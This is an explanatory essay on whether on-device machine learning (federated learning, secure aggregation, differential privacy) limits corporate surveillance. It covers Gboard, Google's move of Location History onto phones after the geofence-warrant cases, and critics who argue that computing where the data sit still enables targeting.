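# On-Device Machine Learning and Surveillance: Who Can Learn from Private Behaviour When the Data Stay on the Phone

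## What on-device machine learning is and what leaves the phone

On-device machine learning means training or running a machine-learning model on a person's own phone, computer or wearable instead of on a company's servers. A model is a program that makes predictions using a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts those numbers until the predictions fit a set of examples. Phone keyboards are the best-documented case. A keyboard model predicts the next word, corrects spelling and suggests emojis, and it does this better after training on what people type. But people type passwords, web addresses and private messages, and few would knowingly give all of that to a company. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, proposed leaving the text on the phones, training there, and sending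 back only the results.

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, also has to learn new words. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) explains how it does so. Each phone lists the words its user typed that are missing from its dictionary, encrypts the list and uploads it. A program on Google's servers counts the words across many phones, adds random noise to the counts, and discards every word whose count falls below a threshold. The method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Google's analysts receive the remaining words with approximate counts. If the system works as its designers intend, the analysts never see a word that only one family uses, and they cannot tell who typed the words they do see.

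At the end of this process, the user knows what she typed, while Google knows what Indonesian speakers type and can change every Indonesian keyboard accordingly. Google is the platform operator here, meaning the company that controls the operating system, app or model on the device and coordinates any shared training. Whether such an operator has learned from private behaviour, and whether anyone should mind, depends a good deal on exactly what left the phone.

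### Three things "on-device" can mean

A company can train a model on its own servers and then ship it to run on the phone. Gangwar (2026), in *SwiftKey's answer to Gboard's Rambler mode has one big privacy advantage*, reported that a test version of the SwiftKey keyboard turns rambling speech into punctuated text entirely offline, unlike the equivalent feature in Gboard, a rival keyboard. The SwiftKey feature doesn't need to send any data from the phone. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* cites faster responses and better privacy as reasons for running keyboard models locally.

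A phone can also adapt a model to its owner and keep the result, which is a rather intimate record of that person's habits. Gboard has a setting for this called "Personalize for you". According to Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better*, the recordings and transcripts used for this stay on the device, and the user can delete them.

Phones can also be used to train a shared model, which Gboard offers under the label "Improve for everyone". Google turns this on by default and lets users turn it off. The two switches sit side by side in the same menu, but they differ on the point that matters most for surveillance, because shared training exists to send the operator what the phones have learned. The usual method is federated learning, in which each phone uses its own data to compute a change to the model's parameters, then sends back that change, called a model update, and keeps the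 data.

### One round of federated learning

Training proceeds in rounds, and the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) divides each round into five steps.

1. The server selects phones, typically between 50 and 5,000 of them, from those that have checked in. A phone checks in only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends each selected phone the current model and a training program.
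3. Each phone trains the model on its own data. Typed text supplies its own answers: the model guesses the next word, the program compares the guess with the word the user really typed, and it shifts the parameters slightly so that the right word becomes more likely.
4. Each phone returns its new parameters, or only the change.
5. The server averages what came back, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

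The average gives more weight to phones with more data. In the notation of McMahan and colleagues, slightly simplified:

w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is the value of a parameter after training on phone k, n_k is the number of training examples on that phone, and n is the number of examples on all the phones in the round. Suppose one phone has 100 examples and ends with a value of 0.2, while another has 300 examples and ends with 0.6. The new shared value is (100/400) × 0.2 + (300/400) × 0.6 = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. A plain average would have given 0.4. The person who types more counts three times as much, which helps accuracy but also means that one person can influence the model more than another.

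The server gets the same result if the phones send only their changes to the parameter. If the parameter was 0.4 at the start of the round, the phones send −0.2 and +0.2. The weighted average of these changes is +0.1, which the server adds to 0.4 to get 0.5 again.

A real model has millions of parameters, and Avent and colleagues report that training one typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days and involves between 100,000 and ten million phones. Letting each phone take many training steps before reporting made this practical. McMahan and colleagues found that it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with reporting after every step. The half-trained model makes no live suggestions to users, and the operator releases the finished version only after testing it.

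An early Gboard trial worked on suggested searches. VentureBeat's *Following Apple, Google tests differential privacy in Gboard for Android* (2017) quotes Google's description of how the phone stored the context of each suggestion and whether the user clicked it, then trained on that history. The training data therefore included users' choices as well as text.

The original paper claims that an update can never contain more information about a person than the raw data did, because processing data cannot add information, and that it will usually contain much less. In some designs, however, an update can still reveal a lot. According to a footnote, if a simple model has one input for each word in the vocabulary, the non-zero entries in a phone's update show exactly which words its owner typed.

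### Secure aggregation

The operator can compute the average without the individual updates, using two totals: the number of examples, and the sum of the phones' values, each multiplied by that phone's number of examples. In the case above, those totals are 400 and 100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6 = 200, so the average is 200/400 = 0.5. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a cryptographic method, secure aggregation, that gives the server such totals and hides each phone's contribution.

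Three phones, A, B and C, hold the numbers 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its own number and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 10, A and C on 3, and B and C on 5.

| Phone | Holds | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10 +3 | 17 |
| B | 7 | −10 +5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −3 −5 | −7 |

The server adds 17, 2 and −7 and gets 12, which is 4 + 7 + 1. Each mask has been added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum, but the number each phone sends stays masked. In the real protocol the numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. With a limit of 100, phone C would send 93 instead of −7, and the total of 112 would wrap to 12. Wrapping lets the phones pick masks at random from the whole range, with every value equally likely, so a masked number on its own gives no information about the original.

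Phones often drop out, which complicates the design. If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server holds 17 + 2 = 19, but the true total for A and B is 11. The extra 8 is the sum of the two masks that C would have cancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each phone split its secrets into shares beforehand and give one share to every other phone, so that enough surviving phones together can rebuild the missing masks. But a dishonest server could then receive C's −7, pretend that C had dropped out, collect the shares for 3 and 5, and compute −7 + 3 + 5 = 1, which is C's private number. To prevent this, each phone also adds a mask of its own and splits that into shares too. For any given phone, the survivors will help rebuild either its pairwise masks or its own mask, but never both.

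The guarantee holds only if more than half of the phones finish, assuming the server follows the rules and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. If the server may lie about who dropped out, more than two thirds must finish. The phones can reach each other only through the server, so they also exchange keys through it, and the 2016 paper acknowledges that an actively malicious server could impersonate phones at that stage. No protocol of this sort can protect a participant if all the others collude. B and C, for example, can subtract their own 7 and 1 from 12 to find A's 4. This is unlikely when the sum includes hundreds or thousands of honest phones, but an operator that could fill the round with fake phones could use the same method.

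The number of pairs was also a problem, since 1,000 phones make 499,500 pairs. *DisAgg* (2026), a paper on more efficient protocols, describes a later protocol in which each phone shares masks with only a few other phones. The masks still cancel, so the server gets only the sum. With the keyboard, Google can therefore find out that at least one person in the group typed a given word, but not which one.

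Federated analytics computes statistics, such as counts of common words, over data that stay on many devices, without training a model. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a close relative of federated learning, with the same privacy principles. Google's security blog gives the example of emojis. Each phone keeps a running count of the ones its user sends, and when it is next idle, charging and on wi-fi, it receives an invitation from Google's server to join a collective count. Google Research's *Federated Analytics*, the 2020 post that introduced the term, describes the same method for a feature that identifies songs playing nearby: the system adds up recognition rates from hundreds of phones before any engineer sees a figure. Federated analytics also includes the discovery of new words.

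### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides the individual values in a sum, but the sum can still reveal them. If the operator learns that A, B and C together hold 12, and a day later that A and B together hold 11, it can work out that C holds 1 without breaking the cryptography. A trained model can leak information in a similar way, because it may fit itself to one person's unusual data.

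Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what comes out. The standard textbook is Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), and the US standards agency NIST, which published guidelines for evaluating such guarantees in 2025, describes it as a way to quantify the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. A procedure K, which must involve some randomness, satisfies it with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

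Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The formula means that adding or removing one person's data can make any result more likely by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, so nobody's data make any difference and the result is useless. The factor grows exponentially with ε, so a larger ε gives weaker protection. The new-word system has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, so the factor is 3. If an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Anna's phone contributed to the word list, seeing the list can raise that to 75 per cent at most. With ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit, since the same belief could in principle rise to 99.995 per cent.

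To achieve the guarantee, engineers cap what any one phone can contribute and add enough random noise to blur a contribution of that size. Many systems also allow a second, tiny number δ (delta), which is roughly the probability that the limit fails. How much privacy a published epsilon provides depends partly on the unit it covers. Google's epsilon of ln 3 allows a factor of up to 3 per phone per week, and because the factors multiply over repeated releases, four weeks of participation allow a factor of up to 81.

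The other question is who adds the noise, and where. If each phone adds its own, as in randomised response, an old survey technique that is the simplest version, the protection holds even against the operator, but the extra noise makes the results less accurate. If the server adds noise once, to the total, a little is enough, but users have to trust the server to do it. The two guarantees can differ greatly, as they did in Google's previous method for finding new words. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024) reports ε = 0.315 for the final list of English words, a factor of about 1.4. But according to Van Overveldt and Ramage, the method offered only ε = 10 per phone per day against a server that looked at individual phones' uploads. An advertisement could truthfully quote the smaller figure and omit the larger one. The values for shared models also vary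 widely. Daly and colleagues list more than thirty Gboard language models with values from 0.994 to 13.69, all on the assumption that the server adds its noise honestly.

### What still reaches the operator

Some information leaves the phone outside the learning process. A phone manual, ManualsLib's *Share Gboard*, lists a switch called "Share usage statistics", which sends statistics on keyboard use to Google and is separate from both learning switches. In October 2026 an Italian phone site's article, *Usi Gboard ogni giorno?*, still advised readers to check Gboard's privacy settings because the app collects usage data as well as learning from typing. Users may also donate recordings of their speech, which Google keeps for up to 18 months and human reviewers may listen to. Usage logs are ordinary data collection, and an app can collect them alongside even careful federated learning.

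In plain federated learning, the operator receives each phone's update before averaging and could inspect it. Secure aggregation exists to prevent this, and a separate field of research studies how much of the text behind an update the operator could reconstruct. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Google system for Gboard in which phones no longer compute updates. Instead, they encrypt the raw training data and upload it to Google's servers, where the training happens inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program they are running.

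Each upload carries a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in sealed processors, releases the decryption keys only to those programs, and the keys expire. Phones upload nothing until Google has published the policies and programs in a public log, so outsiders can check what the programs do, including whether they add the noise. Google's staff see the results the programs release and which uploads each training round uses, but not the contents of the uploads.

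The engineers had practical reasons for the move. For a Japanese language model, the old system got contributions from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones in 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used every one. An English model trained this way matched the existing one on measures such as typing speed, with a privacy budget (the quantity epsilon expresses, here on a related scale) one third the size. The new system also allows outside inspection of the server, which the old one never did. These gains depend on the hardware, however, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current sealed processors have known weaknesses, including side channels, through which an attacker learns secrets from traces such as a program's pattern of memory use.

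They also fall outside the 2019 survey's definition of federated learning, which requires each client's raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". The new system counts as federated learning only under a definition that Google's researchers proposed in 2024, which is based on users' control over their data and has no requirement about where the data are stored. As of May 2026, Google's help page stated that federated learning "doesn’t send the text you speak or type to Google". That is true of the old system, but it is true of the new one only if encrypted text that Google cannot read does not count as text sent to Google.

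The system exists to give the operator totals, such as the list of Indonesian words or a count of emojis. Differential privacy, where an operator uses it, makes these totals less exact, but the operator still receives them. The cryptography does not restrict which totals an operator may request or what it may do with them.

The finished model reaches the operator too, and then every phone that installs it. In an online comic about federated learning by Google AI, a character imagines watching *Star Trek* for the first time and finding that the keyboard already predicts "Picard" after "Captain" because other people have typed it. The model has passed information from their phones to someone who never typed it. Google AI also acknowledges in the comic that a model may memorise rare data from a single phone, and offers differential privacy as the remedy. The EU's data protection supervisor is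 more cautious, advising in a guide to federated learning against simply assuming that the updates or the resulting models are anonymous (European Union, 2025).

The last kind of data that can leave the phone is the output of models that run locally. A transcript or summary made on the phone is new private data, often tidier than the original. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain how Google studies what people do with generative AI features on their devices. According to slides that USENIX published in 2026, encrypted transcripts go to a language model in a sealed processor, the model sorts them into categories, and the analyst sees only noisy counts, with ε = 1 per user. In the illustration, "business meeting" is common enough to appear in the results, but an alien encounter is not. Outputs also leave the phone more directly when its owner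 taps a suggested search, which goes to the search engine like any other.

### Access and use

European law, the most developed body of rules here, bases its duties on two terms. Personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Under this definition, a company could be the controller of data it never sees if it decides what the phones do with them. Regulators and lawyers disagree about whether learned parameters, the numbers inside a trained model, can themselves be personal data.

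People who agree on every technical fact above still disagree about whether on-device machine learning changes who can learn from private behaviour. Some argue that it does, because surveillance needs access to someone's data and a company that receives only a noisy sum lacks that access. On this view, the comic's slogan, "learn from everyone without learning about any one", describes a real achievement. Others argue that a company's power over people comes from the conclusions it draws from data and acts on, rather than from access to the data itself. On their view, an operator that can query millions of phones, ship a model back to them and have it act on each owner's behaviour has this power without reading a single message.

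## The case that local processing limits what companies can learn

The Google researchers who developed federated learning defend it mainly as a form of data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only the data a task needs, combine it with other people's data as early as possible, and let as few people as possible see it along the way. Many privacy policies promise this, but the researchers argue that the design of the system also enforces much of it. In their 2019 survey, Avent and colleagues wrote that federated learning can mitigate "many of the systemic privacy risks and costs" of ordinary machine learning, in which a company first gathers everyone's data in one place.

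Apple uses the method too. The survey lists Apple's QuickType keyboard and the voice classifier for "Hey Siri" as early uses, and Daly and colleagues add that Apple Photos uses federated analytics to identify iconic scenes. The argument therefore matters for the two companies whose operating systems run nearly all smartphones.

### How the argument runs

An update cannot hold more information about a person than the raw data it was computed from, and researchers expect it to hold much less because training has a narrow purpose. Avent and colleagues build this into their definition of federated learning, which calls for "focused" updates that contain the minimum information the task requires. Training a next-word model, for example, requires information about which words tend to follow which, but not about who received a message or when.

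The operator also has little reason to keep a phone's update. The server needs only running totals to compute an average, so it can delete each update once it has added it in. Engineers do have a reason to keep an ordinary training dataset, because they reuse it each time they try a new model.

An update is also hard to reuse. A company with ten years of messages on its servers can later search them for customers who are pregnant, in debt or looking for a new job. Old keyboard updates would help little with such a search, and not at all if the company had deleted them. The company would have to send a new program to the phones, and that program could use only the data still stored there. Avent and colleagues expect apps to limit how much training data they store and for how long.

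The server also cannot easily single anyone out. In the usual design for phones, according to the survey, the server uses no client identifiers and cannot address a particular device, and each phone will probably take part in a given task only once. A police officer with a suspect's name, or an employee curious about a former partner, would have no identifier to search by.

When private data stay on people's phones, the company has no central store for a thief to copy, a broker to buy, a court to demand or a later manager to use for a new purpose. Someone who wants a million people's messages has to get into a million phones, which is much harder than getting into one database unless the phones share a software flaw.

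### A test: Google's location records

Google's location records are a good test of the claim about central stores, because Google first built such a store and then dismantled it. Location History, an optional service, logged a phone's location about every two minutes using GPS, wi-fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and phone masts. According to the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the service could place a phone within 20 metres and work out which floor of a building it was on. Google kept the records in one database, known internally as Sensorvault. Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports that about 592 million accounts, roughly a third of all Google users, had the service switched on in October 2018.

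Google used people's location records to give them a diary of their travels, updates about their commute and suggestions based on where they usually went. Police could also use these records by getting a geofence warrant, which let them draw a line around a crime scene on a map and require Google to disclose which phones had been inside it at the time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and by 2021 they made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

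Google and the Justice Department worked out a three-stage process. Google searched for phones inside the line and gave the police a list without names. The police picked out the phones that interested them and could ask for more of those phones' movements, including movements outside the line. Google then named the owners of the few phones that remained. But Google could not search only part of Sensorvault, so every request required searching all the accounts.

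In the case that reached the Supreme Court, a man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, and the police had no suspect. They asked for an hour of data from within a circle with a radius of 150 metres. They ended up with three names, including Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty. The method could also identify the wrong person. Police in Arizona arrested Jorge Molina, a warehouse worker, for murder because a phone logged into his Google account had been near a shooting. Another man had been using Molina's old phone. Molina spent six days in jail and lost his job.

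In its March brief to the Supreme Court, Google (2026) reported that it had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022, and that the police never replied in over 2,500 of those cases. One warrant would have covered more than a thousand people at a funeral service at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. If the police were still sending requests at anything like the 2020 rate, though, Google objected to only a minority of them.

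In December 2023 Google announced that it would move Location History records to users' phones, where they would appear in a feature called Timeline. The announcement, *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps*, presented the change as a way to give users more control and did not mention the police. Google also cut the default time before automatic deletion from 18 months to three. Users could keep a backup on Google's servers in case they lost their phones, encrypted so that Google could not read it. By July 2025 Google had deleted the old records or moved them to phones, and it told the Court that it could no longer respond to geofence warrants based on Location History.

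The change had drawbacks for users, who could no longer see their Timeline on a computer and risked losing old entries if they ignored the notices. During the changeover, Google also required users to turn off automatic deletion before they could turn on backup, so anyone who wanted protection against a lost phone had to keep a longer record of their movements. The police also lost a tool, for well-founded requests as well as sweeping ones, though it is uncertain how often it helped solve crimes.

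Timeline isolates the effect of where data are stored. The same service went on recording the same kind of data for the same users, and moving the data onto their phones was enough to end a form of search that Google's lawyers had been fighting one warrant at a time. Timeline is not federated learning, since no phone trains a shared model, so it provides no evidence about how much a model update reveals. The result also covers only Location History, the subject of Google's statement to the Court. Google did not claim there that it holds no location data at all.

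The change also left some old data within reach. Resch quotes the government's statement that Google may still hold records that it set aside for warrants or preservation requests received before the deletion. The police can also order a mobile phone company to list every phone that connected to a particular mast, or ask a search company who typed certain words. Federal agencies also buy, without a warrant, location data that the advertising industry has collected from apps. Resch concludes that this kind of surveillance "migrated" when Google left the business. This is a fair objection to the view that Google's change ended location tracking, but it also supports the researchers' argument, because each of these substitutes depends on a company that kept a central store of data.

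### Where the courts stand

On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed in *Chatrie* that the police carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, when they obtained Chatrie's location data from Google. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, held that people can reasonably expect their phone's location records to stay private, even when a company stores the records and the police want only an hour or two of them. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the records as Chatrie's property.

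The ruling requires police to have a valid warrant but does not ban geofence warrants. The justices left a lower court, the Fourth Circuit, to decide whether this one was valid. That court had scheduled a hearing by 20 October 2026, according to a legal news report, Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). The outcome may matter little to Chatrie, because most of the Fourth Circuit's judges have already held that the police relied on the warrant in good faith, which would let prosecutors use the evidence even if the warrant was invalid. The Record, a news site, pointed out that the Supreme Court's decision could still affect other technology companies and older requests to Google.

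Kagan remarked that Google's choice to store the records on its servers "makes no real difference to the user", and in her analysis the user had the same right to privacy wherever the data were. The location of the data does make a large difference to the police. The ruling requires a judge to approve a geofence search, but that approval is no help if the company has nothing to search. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought the Court should have turned the case away, partly because Google's change had made the procedure "now-obsolete". The police can still get a warrant for the phone of someone they already suspect, but they can no longer start with a place and ask Google who was there.

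Google chose to add this protection, and no law required it. Google could in principle remove it with another update to the Maps app, although it would then have to explain the change to several hundred million users.

### The missing guarantee

One weakness of federated learning, which Timeline does not share, is that each phone sends something to the operator. The main objection to the researchers' case is that the basic method has no formal guarantee of privacy, meaning a mathematical limit on what the operator can learn, whatever it tries. The researchers concede this. Five of the six people who wrote the 2024 paper by Daly and colleagues also worked on the 2019 survey, and the paper summarises practice between 2017 and 2020 as "No formal anonymization". It adds that a dishonest or compromised operator could have analysed individual updates to infer private details about their senders.

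An update contains no more information than the raw data, but this does not answer the objection. The update could still reveal everything in the raw data. It can also take up far more space than the data used to produce it. A model with a million four-byte parameters produces an update of about four megabytes, whereas 2,000 typed words take up roughly 12 kilobytes. Whether the update reveals those words depends on the model and the training, and researchers have tested this by attacking such systems.

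The researchers have therefore added secure aggregation and differential privacy to the basic method. But for Gboard's language models, Google's server adds the noise that differential privacy requires, so users have to trust Google to add it.

Distributed differential privacy is meant to remove the need for that trust. Each phone adds a little noise to its report before secure aggregation combines the reports. Suppose 10,000 phones each report 1 if their owner used a certain emoji and 0 if not, and 3,000 owners did. Each phone adds random noise, typically about 0.1 in size. The sum of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of phones, so the noise in the total is about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The server gets a figure close to 3,000, and the noise is ten times any one person's contribution. If each phone had to hide its own report behind noise of size 10, the noise in the total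 would be about 10 × 100 = 1,000, and the answer would be nearly useless.

The small amount of noise protects people only while secure aggregation hides the individual reports. A server that received one phone's report of 0.97 could tell that the answer was 1. In practice, the protection has also fallen short of the theory. Google used distributed differential privacy to train the Android feature that guesses which words a user wants to select, but Daly and colleagues report that the noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee. The best-known way to get more protection from the same noise is to choose participants at random, so nobody can be sure who took part. Google's system could not do this, because phones join when they are idle and charging. The engineers instead tested whether the trained model had memorised unusual data, which can reveal leaks but can't rule them out.

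Daly and colleagues also warn that an operator can expose one real person's data by inserting specially made messages into a round of secure aggregation. They know of no defence that is both robust and practical at scale. Users therefore still have to trust the operator a good deal, and the researchers' more recent work concentrates on letting outsiders check what the server does.

### From "on the device" to claims that outsiders can check

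When Google introduced federated learning to the public in 2017, it described a method for "keeping all the training data on device". The 2019 definition kept that condition, and the 2024 one dropped it in favour of users' control, which extends to which computations may use their data and how well those computations conceal individuals. Daly and colleagues set out the change as a progression:

| Period | Limits on what the operator can see | Limits on what the results reveal | What outsiders can check |
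|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Raw data stay on the phone; the server combines updates at once | No formal limit | Published code, with difficulty |
| 2021–2024 | Secure aggregation can also hide single updates | Differential privacy, at its strongest only if the server is honest | No improvement |
| 2025 onwards (a goal) | Data on the phone or in the cloud, open only to approved programs and for a limited time | Strong differential privacy even against a malicious operator | Phones can verify the server's programs |

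The last column weakens the earlier claims most. On the researchers' own assessment, outsiders' ability to verify federated learning did not improve between 2017 and 2024, while Google was using it in Gboard and Apple was using it on the iPhone. Users had to take the companies' word for what happened on the servers. Daly and colleagues now write that calling a system federated learning "is not (and has never been) sufficient" to describe its privacy, and that companies should explain how each system handles each principle. They also want users to see a readable summary of every computation that used their data, and to be able to let an organisation they trust choose computations for them.

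Convenience was a reason for the new definition, as well as privacy. Phones have limited memory, and according to Daly and colleagues the existing systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, when leading language models had hundreds of billions. Coordinating millions of phones with different hardware and software was also constantly difficult. Moving the training to Google's servers solves both problems. A sceptic could fairly say that the researchers dropped the requirement to keep data on the phone once it got in the way. They would reply that the requirement was only ever a means of protecting privacy, and that a server whose programs outsiders can inspect protects people better than an update sent to a server they can't. That is a good reply if the inspection works, and Google's newer Gboard system, which trains on encrypted uploads inside trusted execution environments,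 goes some way towards making inspection possible.

### What holds without the additions

Much of the original argument holds even for basic federated learning, without secure aggregation, noise or sealed processors, if the operator deletes updates as it promises. Nobody can steal an archive of messages that the company never collected. Neither a court order to the company nor a new owner's search of its servers will turn up a customer's typing from last year. These protections, like Timeline's, depend on where the data are stored and need no mathematics.

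These limits protect past behaviour better than future behaviour. An operator that chose or was ordered to save each update as it arrived could start building an archive the next day, and with the basic method users would have no way to find out. The claims that updates serve one task and exist only briefly also depend on the operator's behaviour, which can change. Secure aggregation makes such a change harder, so it matters even to people who trust the company today.

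In Google's newer Gboard system, phones upload encrypted training data, so the company again holds a central store for a limited time. A thief or a police officer who obtained the files could not read them without the keys. The oldest argument for local processing, that the company has nothing to hand over, therefore depends in this system on the newest protections, which are the hardware and the public checks on it.

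## The case that local processing leaves surveillance in place

Defenders of local processing focus mostly on data access, meaning who can see or hold someone's data. Critics worry more about data use, which means drawing conclusions from data or acting on them, whether or not anyone sees the data. Suppose a lender wants to advertise expensive loans to people who are short of money. It could upload everyone's browsing history, use a model on its servers to identify people who look desperate, and send them an advertisement. Or it could send the model to the phones, score each history there, and have its app show the advertisement wherever the score is high. The second method avoids the risks of a central store, but the same people see the same advertisement. Secure aggregation and differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because they limit what the lender can find out about a person, not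 what the app may do with the score.

Whether on-device processing counts as surveillance depends on the definition. It doesn't if surveillance means that somebody is watching. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) uses a wider definition from the sociologist David Lyon, who describes surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. A program can do all of this without anyone watching. It is systematic if it runs on every phone and routine if it runs every night, and its output can go straight into an advertisement, a ranking or a price without a clerk having to read a file first.

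Lyon's work also describes how marketers use postcodes to decide which neighbourhoods get good service and discounts. People in the other neighbourhoods get worse offers, even though a postcode doesn't identify anyone.

The definition is broad, and surveillance in this sense is not necessarily wrong. A hospital that monitors its patients' hearts pays systematic attention to personal details in order to protect people. A keyboard that fixes spelling also processes what its owner types, though it can only loosely be said to influence or direct her. The critics' case is stronger when the operator, rather than the phone's owner, chooses the purpose.

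### Surveillance with every technique working

Yew and her colleagues, computer scientists at Brown University, assume that privacy techniques work as intended. The cryptography holds, the noise is large enough and nobody reconstructs the private data. They then ask what companies can do with such techniques, so better cryptography would not answer their argument. They focus on companies that use the techniques to get at data that were previously out of reach, and leave out most cases in which a company uses them to protect something it already did.

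Yew and colleagues trace the motive to the law. Most privacy statutes attach their duties to data about identifiable people, and the duties grow heavier as the data become easier to link to someone. A company can avoid many of those duties by transforming data until they point to nobody, or by not collecting them at all. Yew and colleagues also quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who are not hostile to differential privacy, since Roth co-wrote the standard textbook on it. Kearns and Roth observed that Apple and Google had both used the technique to gather "data that the companies had previously not been gathering at all", instead of adding protection to datasets they already had. On that account, the promise of noise made it easier to collect new data from people's devices.

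Yew and colleagues then follow a machine-learning system through three stages, beginning with the data. A method called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other their lists. One common version scrambles each record twice. Suppose a customer's email address corresponds to the number 5. A shop multiplies this by its secret number, 3, and sends 15 to an advertising company, which multiplies it by its own secret, 7, and gets 105. The advertising company also has the address, so it sends over 5 × 7 = 35, and the shop multiplies that by 3 and also gets 105. The match shows that both records belong to one person, and customers on only one list stay hidden. Real systems replace the multiplication with an operation the other side can't undo.

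Yew and colleagues recount that Mastercard sold Google customer data in 2018 so that Google could find out whether its advertisements led to purchases in physical shops. Google's spokesperson described encryption that kept each side from seeing the other's identifiable information. Companies once had good reasons to keep such records apart, because sharing them exposed customers' details and gave away something valuable. Private set intersection removes both reasons. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has argued that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which people disclosed it, so a patient may tell her doctor what she would not tell her bank. Yew and colleagues think that joining records of doctors' visits and food shopping breaks those norms even if nobody reads either one. Their example of insurers using such joined records to set prices is hypothetical, and how much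 a join reveals depends on whether the companies extract a row for each customer or only a total.

The second stage is computation, which happens on users' devices or on encrypted data. The main technique for encrypted data is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, so that only the data's owner can read the result. Security researchers like both approaches because people no longer have to trust a company's servers. Yew and colleagues worry that nobody will then be responsible for what the computation does. In the 1990s Nissenbaum described "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that none of them is held responsible. Computing on encrypted data spreads the work among a model developer, a cloud provider and others. With federated learning there is arguably no one to hold responsible, since the company never holds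 the data and the processing takes place on the user's phone. European law might treat the users as controllers of a process they don't know about.

Yew and colleagues support this with complaints filed in the EU about Microsoft's software for schools. According to the complaints, Microsoft calls itself only a processor of pupils' data and calls the school district the controller, although Microsoft sets the terms and the schools lack the money and expertise to check what it does. This is decent evidence that large companies push responsibility onto their customers, but the complaints concern ordinary software, so they do not show that federated learning helps companies do this.

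The argument applies most directly to phones at the last stage, when the finished model is used. A model affects everyone it is used on, including people whose data never trained it. Recommendation systems suggest films to one person because people with similar tastes liked them. Language models can infer private facts from innocent remarks. In one experiment that Yew and colleagues describe, a model inferred that a commuter probably lived in Melbourne from his complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers there have to make.

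Yew and colleagues accept that more privacy protection typically makes a model less useful, as privacy researchers usually assume, but deny that it always does. A model that memorises individuals makes poor predictions about strangers. Differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect the model, which can push training towards patterns that hold for people in general. Those patterns help a company predict someone it has never seen, so in such a case stronger privacy for the people in the training data would mean better targeting of everyone else. Yew and colleagues also quote a participant in a 2023 study of these techniques who thought privacy ruled out any use of their data: "if there's privacy, then you're not using my data."

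### Control of the devices as a substitute for data

Two companies need special cryptography to join their separate databases, but the maker of a phone's operating system does not, because the owner's messages, photographs, searches and movements are already together on one device. *Into the iPhone* (Veale, 2026), by Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, starts from this fact. It responds to one of the defenders' better points, that a company without an archive would have to send out a new program each time it wanted to learn something new. Operating-system companies send out new programs all the time, and Veale describes phone users as living in a "perpetual beta", with software that changes constantly in response to how people use it.

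Regulators and lawyers tend to look for companies that collect, accumulate or access data. Veale points out that a company in control of enough devices doesn't need to do any of these, since it can compute over the data where they are. "Infrastructure is effectively a substitute for data amalgamation," he writes. He also argues that companies would prefer to leave the data on the device. If Apple uploaded everything that passes through its phones, customers would notice, regulators would object, and the company would take on an enormous legal liability.

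His example of the method is Iconic Scenes, the Apple feature that learns which places people like to photograph. A model on each iPhone labels what is in the owner's pictures. The phone then adds noise to the label and the location, and sends the noisy version to Apple. Apple combines a huge number of these reports into a database of what people photograph and where, which it uses to choose better covers for people's photo albums.

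Veale then imagines a company with Apple's reach using the same method to locate every LGBT venue in a city. Programs on the phones could estimate from search histories and user profiles which owners were likely to be LGBT, and combine this with the places those owners regularly went according to their mapping apps. The company would receive a list of places where these owners gather. If the groups were large enough, it could argue that the list was information about the city and not about any person, and the statistics might well support that claim. The company would not know who went to any of the venues, but a government that persecutes gay people could still send the police to the addresses.

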